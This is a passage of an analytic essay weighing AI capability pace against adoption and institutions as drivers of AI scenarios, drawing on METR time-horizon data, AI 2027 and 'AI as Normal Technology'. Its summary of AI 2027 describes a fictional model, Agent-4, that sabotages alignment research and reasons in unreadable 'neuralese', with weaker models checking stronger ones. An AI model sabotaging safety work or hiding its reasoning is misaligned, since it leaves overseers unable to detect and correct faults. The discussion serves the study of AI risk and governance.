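# Capability Pace and Diffusion as Rival Drivers of AI Scenarios

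## What capability pace and diffusion mean in AI scenarios

An AI scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence, and the society that uses it, might develop over a period of years. Governments, research groups and individual writers have published many, with endings that range from a modest gain in office productivity to AI systems that no human institution controls. The different endings reflect a disagreement about what drives events. One view is that the speed at which AI systems improve determines who governs, who holds power and how large the risks are. The other is that adoption, organisations and institutions determine how quickly AI affects society and in what ways, however fast the systems improve.

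*Capability pace* is how fast the most advanced AI systems become able to do new or harder tasks. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in work, rules and organisations that it needs. *Adoption* is the part of diffusion in which a person or organisation decides to use a technology and how much to use it. The *pace-first view* is that capability pace decides most of what matters in AI's future. The *diffusion-first view* is that adoption, organisations and institutions do.

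### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives the probability of something that later events will confirm or refute. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the AI forecaster Cotra (2026) reviewed a January 2026 forecast of how long a software task the best AI system could complete by the end of the year, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Cotra's median estimate was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, Cotra thought these numbers were much too conservative.

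A *scenario set* is a group of possible futures meant to be compared, and they need not have probabilities attached. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five contrasting futures without assessing how likely they are. A department can work through how a draft policy, such as a retraining scheme, would fare in each one. This can be useful even if none of the five comes true, and GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several.

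The two forms sometimes overlap. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's dated narrative of very fast AI progress, is a scenario in form, but its writers still check events against its calendar. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up AI progress at one company by an amount that the story doesn't reach until five months later.

Scenario builders must choose the factors on which their futures will differ. GO-Science calls these *critical uncertainties*, and a factor qualifies only if it is both highly important and highly uncertain. Population ageing, for instance, matters a great deal to a pension system, but demographers can predict it fairly well five years ahead, so it could stay the same in every scenario. GO-Science lists capability and adoption separately and scores each from 1 to 5. It generally assumes that adoption rises with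 capability, because people trust reliable systems and can put them to more uses. But it also allows that law, culture, organisational habits or restricted access could keep adoption low while capability rises.

A *branch point* is a decision or event in a scenario after which the story splits into different endings. The branch point in *AI 2027* comes when the people overseeing the leading AI project choose between slowing down and racing on. A scenario builder who scores capability on an axis fixes its pace before the story begins, but at a branch point, someone's action within the story may change that pace.

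### From invention to reorganised work

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Narayanan uses older research on how innovations spread to divide a technology's path into stages. Each stage has its own measure and limits on speed.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
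| Innovation: products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps people | Poor reliability; the last stretch of work to make a product usable |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Surveys | Time to learn; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

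A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to produce language, including computer code. Once such a model can write working code, the capability exists, but few people benefit from it yet. A company then has to build an editor that gives the model the right files, runs the code and lets a programmer undo a bad change. People can then start using it, such as a shop owner with no programming training who makes a small booking app. Adaptation is the slow part, because if anyone can have custom software made, firms have to rethink what they buy, who maintains it and who is liable when it fails.

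Capability pace belongs to the first stage, and early adoption and adaptation make up diffusion. Products are harder to classify because they can raise what the whole system achieves without changing the model, as when an editor lets a model test its own code. GO-Science expects gains of this kind even if underlying progress slows sharply. A workable distinction is to treat what a system can do when a competent tester sets it up as capability, and what people and organisations then do with it as diffusion.

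Diffusion also affects capability pace. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption holds back innovation. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. AI developers are adopters too, and when their researchers use one model to build the next, a change in how a single company works can raise capability pace directly, long before the rest of the economy reorganises.

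### How researchers measure capability pace

The best-known measure is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople widely share METR's chart of time horizons, and that the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

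METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and software that let it act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. One can write the curve as

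p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *p* the chance that the agent succeeds, *H* the 50% time horizon and *b* a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *H* the chance is one half, whatever the value of *b*. The curve is an average over uneven results. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

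In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure in a METR paper. They put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, according to GO-Science, the horizon had reached about 12 hours. Growth had also sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the rapid improvement continued and was getting harder to measure. METR's earlier tasks gave no reliable values above 16 hours, and the November update added much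 longer ones.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their absolute level. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

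A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. If so, "exponential" describes the growth of a particular measure, and how fast ability itself is growing remains an open question.

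The time horizon leaves out factors that directly affect diffusion. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; agents usually finish several times faster. The people who set the times start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, so an employee who knew the project would often need less time. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored on overall quality rather than only on what an automatic test can check.

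Models show the same weakness in open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although newer models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its capability index.

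OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of its researchers' actual two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Naam argues that such data prove the famous charts misleading. Naam finds that, at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

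The choice of 80% matters a good deal. Under METR's formula, OpenAI's two pairs of figures imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The implied 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. A curve drawn from two points is crude, and the 80% values fall well outside the range of the data, but Naam's ratios also put OpenAI's own figure near 12 minutes. Agents seem to be quickly becoming able to do longer tasks some of the time, but becoming dependable on short ones much more slowly. A firm that wants to hand over work without checking it needs dependability, so on this evidence the 50% horizon could rise fast while adoption stays slow.

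### What "master driver" can mean

Someone who calls capability pace the "master driver" of AI's future may be making as many as three claims. The *uncertainty claim* is that pace is very hard to predict. The *importance claim* is that outcomes vary more with pace than with anything else. The *independence claim* is that pace does not depend on what the people in the scenario do.

The uncertainty claim has good support. METR's estimate for the model that made Cotra revise the January forecast was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Close observers are also revising their forecasts by a year or so within months. Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Until November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group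 who most strongly expected fast progress, gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. That month the whole group moved its forecast to some point in 2027, largely because of one new METR estimate.

The importance claim needs different evidence. How much an outcome varies because of pace depends on two quantities, which one can multiply for a rough answer:

variation due to pace ≈ (uncertainty about pace) × (response of the outcome to pace)

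The uncertainty claim covers only capability pace. Suppose new models make an unknown number of new uses of AI possible in a hospital each year, somewhere between 10 and 100, but the hospital can test and approve only four. The hospital gets four new uses a year even though pace is uncertain by a factor of ten. Approval is the *bottleneck*, the slowest necessary step, so doubling the approval staff would double the number of new uses. A criminal group trying to break into a bank, by contrast, doesn't need a committee's approval or a retraining programme, only access to a capable enough system, so its success may follow pace closely. The importance claim can therefore be true of some outcomes and false of others, and people who disagree about it may have different outcomes in mind.

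The forecast by Lifland and colleagues is made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which implies that people could slow AI down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents doing a growing share of the company's research work, but people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. A scenario in which such choices change the speed of progress has an *endogenous pace*, meaning that the pace depends on events in the scenario and is not assumed at the start.

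A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A civil servant may have no idea whether time horizons will keep doubling, expect procurement rules and court decisions to matter more than capability over the next ten years, and think that an angry public could slow the laboratories down. That person accepts the uncertainty claim and rejects the other two, but can still sensibly use capability as an axis in a scenario set. A campaigner for a pause in AI development may hold the importance claim very firmly but has to reject independence, since a pause is an attempt to change the pace. Rejecting independence can also strengthen the uncertainty claim, because a forecaster who cannot predict whether a laboratory will pause cannot predict how fast its systems will improve.

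## The view that capability pace decides the outcome

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the pace-first view, which rests on the importance claim. The AI Futures Project published this month-by-month story in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The writers drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out government and company decisions.

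### The story of *AI 2027* up to its branch point

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AI that is good at AI research, because the more of its own research it can automate, the faster it can pull away from its American competitors and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. Each model helps build the next. A progress multiplier measures this help. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI improves the company's algorithms as much as a week and a half without it.

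| Date in the story | Model | Ability | Progress multiplier | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well but handles long tasks badly | 1.5 | OpenBrain, then the public |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 | OpenBrain; China after a theft in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better, faster and more cheaply than the best human | 4, rising to 10 by June | OpenBrain; the public gets a smaller version in July |
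| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | About 50 | OpenBrain |

By June 2027, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. The best still help choose experiments, but they wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. DeepCent goes from about six months behind in mid-2026 to two months behind by August 2027, largely because of the stolen Agent-2, but it has half of OpenBrain's computing power and its research is moving more slowly.

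In September, Agent-3 finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some *alignment* research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This suggests Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage that research. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and return to Agent-3, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could let China take the lead. In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House responds to the outcry by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. This small group must decide whether to race on or slow down, and the scenario has a different ending for each choice.

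Most of the writers expected events to move more slowly than this. A note in *AI 2027* gives 2027 as their single most likely year for human-level AI, with somewhat later medians. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by publication, and others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. The medians have kept moving since. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that can fully replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

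The details are less likely still. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that a writer who picks the most likely event every month ends up with too calm a story. A startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month would never appear in such a story, yet it is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years. The team therefore chose specific events that it considered improbable and tried to get the overall shape right. That shape depends on inferring that a fast pace leads to weaker governance, concentrated power and greater risk.

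### Less time for institutions to react

Laws, elections and court cases take roughly the same time however fast AI improves. A rough measure of the problem is

capability steps per decision = (time an institution needs to decide) / (time between capability steps)

Suppose a legislature needs 18 months to pass a law. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow about sixfold in that time. If they double every four months, they grow about 23-fold, and by the time the law passes, AI systems are quite unlike those its drafters studied.

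MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this mismatch asymmetric acceleration. If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. But people's thinking, learning and negotiating are hard to speed up, and many institutions follow rigid schedules. They imagine the last century's technology and politics compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that having only 24 hours to decide would probably have led to a much riskier course.

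In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander concludes that if events move as fast as the scenario describes, there is no time for a grassroots safety campaign or safety legislation. Safety then depends on a company's leaders, its alignment team and how willing its other employees are to object.

How far this follows depends on the institution, since reaction times aren't all fixed. In *AI 2027* itself, Congress does no more than issue subpoenas after the leak, but the White House sets up a new governing committee within the month. The fast pace there moves power from slow, open bodies to small ones that can act at once, so some governance remains. Governments can also decide in advance. A law requiring companies to publish safety cases (reasoned arguments that a system is safe) needs no new vote when the next model appears. Alexander thinks such a rule would raise the number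 of people examining a company's plans from tens to hundreds.

The acceleration would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest speed-ups in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. An agency that approves medicines would therefore have more time to respond to each advance than one that defends computer networks. The argument about governance is strongest for harms that come directly from a new capability, and much weaker where a slow process, such as a clinical trial, must finish before the capability reaches the public.

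### How a short lead becomes a large gap

The argument about concentration starts from a simple product:

gap in capability = (lead in time) × (pace of progress)

A company six months ahead of its rival leads by about one modest upgrade at the normal pace of progress, but at ten times that pace, the same lead is worth five years of normal progress. That is more than the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models that, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, came out about four years apart. GPT-2 produced grammatical but mostly meaningless text, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law.

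This calculation assumes that the lead stays at six months while the pace rises tenfold. That holds if the speed-up comes from the leader's own AI systems and the rival gets none of it until it has built systems just as good. The leader then gains five years of normal progress in the six months before its rival speeds up. If both companies instead speed up on the same day, perhaps because both can rent the same research model, the gap remains half a year of normal progress, which the rival can cover in about 18 days. Faster progress by itself therefore reduces the time by which a company leads, and it produces a large gap in capability only when one company keeps the speed-up to itself.

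In the story, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, and China stays close through theft. Even so, DeepCent's two-month lag in August is serious. OpenBrain's multiplier on algorithmic progress rises from 10 to 25 over those two months, so the lag amounts to between 20 months and four years of algorithmic progress at human speed. The overall gap is smaller because about half of AI progress comes from added computing power, which grows at its usual rate in the story.

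A large gap may also be short-lived. *AI 2027* gives the example of a field in which human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years. AI researchers working 100 times as fast would reach the same limit in roughly 18 to 36 days, after which the leader would stall and its rivals could catch up. The lead then matters only if the leader uses it to do something its rivals can't undo, such as disabling their weapons or computers. A rival who foresees this might act first. Alexander imagines China learning that the United States will have superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) three months before China does. China would then weigh strikes on American data centres against a deal.

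Evidence from 2026 supports the story's assumption about the size of the lead better than its assumptions about politics. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, cites an index that puts Chinese models about four months behind, though the forecasters suspect the true gap is larger. They had seen no sign of the Chinese government merging its AI companies into one project, as it does in the story in mid-2026.

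Power also becomes concentrated inside the leading country. AI 2027's *Summary* argues that the public already lags months behind what companies have internally, and that once AI automates AI research, those months will mean a huge gap in capability. A few executives and officials would then make the crucial decisions with little oversight, even though they stand to lose power if they slow down. Alexander expected that, if developers succeed in making AI obedient, power would by default end up with a double-digit number of people. Faster progress makes secrecy more harmful to everyone outside, but OpenBrain chooses to be secretive. It withholds Agent-2 partly because the model is dangerous and partly because the company would rather concentrate on its own research. If it had to report its internal models to Congress, the public would know more even if capabilities advanced at the same pace.

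### Safety work against the clock

To be sure of a new system, a company has to finish testing it before using it to build the next one. In the story, humans need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in a day. If "several" means three, a month of Agent-3's work creates three months of checking. OpenBrain gives part of the job to Agent-2, which makes the workload manageable but leaves a weaker model checking a stronger one. When worrying evidence about Agent-4 appears, the company can run further tests only while its two-month lead lasts. That might be enough time to test a small improvement in a slower race, but here the tests have to cover a change from AI that codes well to AI that outperforms every human researcher.

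Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a good ending in which a pause of two or three months wasn't long enough to solve alignment. They couldn't make one seem realistic, because it needed too much geopolitical luck. Their failure suggests that the story's assumptions fit together tightly, but it is weak evidence that no such ending is possible.

In AI 2027, more AI labour produces more safety results without giving OpenBrain more reason to trust them. This is how AI 2027 answers the objection that faster research should include faster safety research. OpenBrain's plan relies on the same reasoning as the objection, that if hundreds of thousands of AI researchers can improve algorithms 50 times as quickly, they could work on alignment too. But progress on alignment is harder to check. A new algorithm either raises a test score or doesn't, so training can reward real success.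 Outside a few narrow fields, training can't distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest, so it may reward the appearance of honesty. Agent-4 also does much of the alignment research while it is itself the system under suspicion.

The argument is coherent, but it also depends on whether people can read the models' reasoning. *AI 2027* has its models think in "neuralese", internal strings of numbers that people can't read. It says that if the models that first automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, developers will find misalignment much easier to notice, and the story will be importantly different and more optimistic. Two worlds with the same capability pace could therefore face quite different levels of risk, because one engineering decision affects how hard it is to find a fault in the time available.

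### Whether the boldest adopters set the speed

All three inferences assume that someone puts new capabilities to use quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, expect safety concerns to keep adoption slow in high-stakes work. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Alexander and colleagues reply in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that such examples concern only the most conservative users, and that the most aggressive users will determine the speed of adoption.

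They also argue that AI now spreads differently because a general model fits into existing work, much as a paralegal does in a lawyer's office. Individuals can therefore start using it without their institution's agreement, and sometimes against its rules. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the software to its records and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can type the plan into a chatbot.

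The reply cites evidence that AI is widely used. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another that adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of programmers, 62% already used AI to write code. Among government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. These figures show that professionals in cautious fields adopt AI quickly when they can do so on their own. But they measure how many people use AI and not how often it changes their decisions, such as whether a doctor revises a plan after asking a chatbot to check it for red flags. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

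Alexander and colleagues answer that hours are the wrong measure, since one short session can have large consequences. Their example is the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025, which resembled what four popular chatbots recommended when asked for a tariff policy. The government denies having used AI, and the resemblance can't show whether it did, because officials and chatbots may have arrived at the same crude formula separately. If the government did use AI, the tariffs are an excellent example, but they are the only one the paper gives of a single session affecting national policy.

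Another example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update in 2025, it called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abusive posts for hours. The company briefly took it down, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. This is good evidence that a bold company will release a system without proper checks and that the public will forgive it. We can infer little from it about hospitals or courts, where a mistake harms the user far more than a wrong answer on social media.

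The coding figures have a different weakness, which Alexander and colleagues raise in a footnote. A study had found that AI made programmers slower. They take this as support, reasoning that if people adopt a harmful tool so quickly, they will adopt a useful one even faster. That is a fair point about adoption, but it also means that rapid adoption can't serve as evidence of the rapid effects that the pace-first view needs.

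The boldest users of AI seem to set the speed for everyone when they don't need anyone else's cooperation. Hackers don't need it, and neither do armies that use AI against an enemy, so cautious people have to respond to both immediately. A software company that halves its costs can force its competitors to follow. But a lawyer who drafts with AI still has to wait for the judge and follow the court's rules, and lawyers who cited cases that a chatbot had invented had to admit it in court. Alexander and colleagues accept that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they need robots or refitted factories. Most of their case rests on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and whether those few users would be enough to decide the outcome is a separate question.

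### Who holds the view

Some leaders of AI companies reason similarly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the long essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Kahn (2026) thought it more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. The extracts in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* describe a smooth rise in AI's cognitive abilities despite swings in public opinion. Amodei also wrote there that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. Such a forecast calls for caution because it can help a company attract investors.

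But people who want to restrain the companies make similar forecasts. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect very fast progress, but reject the idea that everything depends on alignment. They think even obedient AI would leave societies very little time to control new weapons or deal with new opportunities for autocrats.

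The view also doesn't require confidence that progress will be fast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median estimate for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of AI improving AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%. This was their main disagreement, though they also differed over how well such systems would treat people. Both thought that even the lower figure was high enough that society needed a serious plan.

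## The view that adoption and institutions decide the outcome

The best-known case for the diffusion-first view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects depend on how people and institutions use it.

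Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reduces the thesis to a claim about causes. A long chain of steps connects a rise in capability to an effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when someone deploys AI, and people can intervene at many points along the way. The speed of capability development therefore matters less, which contradicts the importance claim.

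Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that capability is the hardest thing to predict. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a forecast whose technical predictions proved remarkably accurate, while its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong, even about the direction of the effects. One forecast is a small sample, but it is some evidence against treating capability pace as the main uncertainty.

### Speed limits from the laboratory to the workplace

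The first of the four stages, *methods*, slows when researchers concentrate on the same ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, but one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. They cite an analysis of more than a billion citations that found new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. This is the weakest of the four limits, because a field can still advance quickly by improving an old idea. For example, METR's time horizons grew from minutes to hours while the transformer was dominant.

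Turning a method into a product takes longer when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But a car can kill someone, so developers could make each round only slightly more ambitious than the last, and the process took over two decades. Office software is less dangerous, but companies have a lot of unwritten knowledge, and privacy rules limit what they can share. The loop may therefore have to run separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

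*Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, raises the possibility that a system that is extremely good at some tasks will have general skills that carry over to other tasks without much feedback. Self-driving cars don't test this possibility, because their software learned only to drive. If an AI system could learn a hospital's routines as a newly hired doctor does, the feedback loop would be much shorter.

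The essay's other main evidence comes from about 50 tools that predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none uses a transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety, since testers can't anticipate everything a complex model will do. The sepsis tool, for example, failed in hospitals because Epic had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the tool looked accurate in tests, but a warning is useful only before the doctor prescribes them.

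A better model has not removed the difficulty. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* discusses a 2026 trial of the tool's second version at several centres. This version was better at telling patients with sepsis from those without, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, so staff had to respond to four to eight alerts for each real case.

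The other tools may use old methods for a different reason. If nobody can predict very well whether a defendant will reoffend, a court loses little by using a simple model instead of a complex one. The 50 tools would then be poor evidence about uses where a better model clearly does a better job.

*Individual learning* is slow even when people get access immediately. For almost a year, ChatGPT users could choose "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, but fewer than 1% used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began selecting these models automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor present the initial low use as evidence of slow diffusion. The later rise suggests that a product change can quickly remove a barrier that looked like habit, although it doesn't show that people learned to do anything new with the better answers.

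Organisational and legal change often needs many people to agree. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks. AI may also speed up a step that wasn't causing the delay, or set off an arms race. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write longer filings, neither side gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

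### If methods improved arbitrarily fast

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". One can express the idea as a sum:

time to impact = methods + products + individual learning + organisational change

Suppose these stages take 4, 5, 5 and 15 years, for a total of 29. If researchers could invent the method overnight, the total would fall only to 25. The numbers are made up and real stages overlap, but the example shows why the view doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down.

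Interest in the essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought these new readers had misunderstood it. The quality of a model is not evidence of how quickly organisations change. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that even recursive self-improvement would follow the usual pattern, though according to a footnote in the guide, the thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

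The sum also assumes that better methods don't shorten the later stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, identifies this as a central disagreement. Those who expect rapid diffusion think highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. In that case, better methods would shorten the product and learning stages too.

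Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This is convincing where someone else, such as a drug regulator or a court, has to agree. It is less convincing for products and individual learning, where the sudden rise in the use of thinking models shows how much can depend on design. In the example above, also cutting those two stages to zero would still leave 15 years of organisational change. A new firm built around AI could avoid much of that because it has no old organisation to change, but it would still need customers and licences.

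### Governing AI where people use it

If harm arises at deployment, governments can act there. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. Regulators responded with new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers that halt it, without having to restrict research on algorithms.

Narayanan and Kapoor approach the risk of losing control of AI in the same way. They accept that capabilities are likely to keep rising indefinitely, but argue that a capable system is dangerous only if it also has power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. They would therefore limit what each system can reach. For example, a bank might let an AI agent read invoices and prepare payments, have a separate program verify each payment, and keep records that auditors can check. In their guide, they argue that such measures can keep AI under control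 without alignment, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard.

This works only if people withhold power from systems they can't yet trust. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, because a system would have to prove itself in less critical work first. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, counters that people already give AI access to consequential decisions, and cites the American armed forces' wide use of AI. Competition can make giving AI this access valuable before anyone has shown that it is safe, as it does for OpenBrain in *AI 2027*.

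Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in May 2026 that slow diffusion also gives no protection against deliberate misuse. Their answer is *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. To guard against biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

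They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. They estimate that the public gets access to the most advanced capabilities within a few months, so restrictions delay access only briefly. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license models and control what researchers may publish.

But resilience depends on legislatures, agencies, schools and hospitals, which are slow to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at coordinating such work. They also recall that early in the internet's history, attackers had a clear advantage and 15-year-olds could take down major websites. Slow diffusion among defenders increases the danger if a criminal can use a new capability within days but a hospital needs years to replace its software.

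### Short leads and national power

In *AI 2027*, a lead of a few months can decide who holds power. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a lead matters little if countries need decades to benefit from AI, so they advise governments to promote diffusion instead of racing to build the most capable system.

They drew on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout their economies than by being first to invent it. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemical innovation, but the United States had a broader base of mechanical engineering skill, which helped it spread new manufacturing methods and become the leading industrial power.

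Ding's argument concerns economic strength that countries build over decades. It applies less to a cyberattack or a new weapon, which an army can use without retraining a workforce. Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed short leads but explicitly set aside military AI, where such leads may matter most.

They are more worried that safety measures could concentrate power. In the slides for his talk, Narayanan warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments and make society less resilient. A rule allowing only three licensed companies to build advanced AI, for example, would leave everyone dependent on those three.

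### Institutions that can change

In November 2026, the view's proponents restated it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which also announced a nonprofit research organisation called STABL. They placed responses to AI on a two-by-two chart, with the vertical axis showing how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society and the horizontal axis showing how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and effect.

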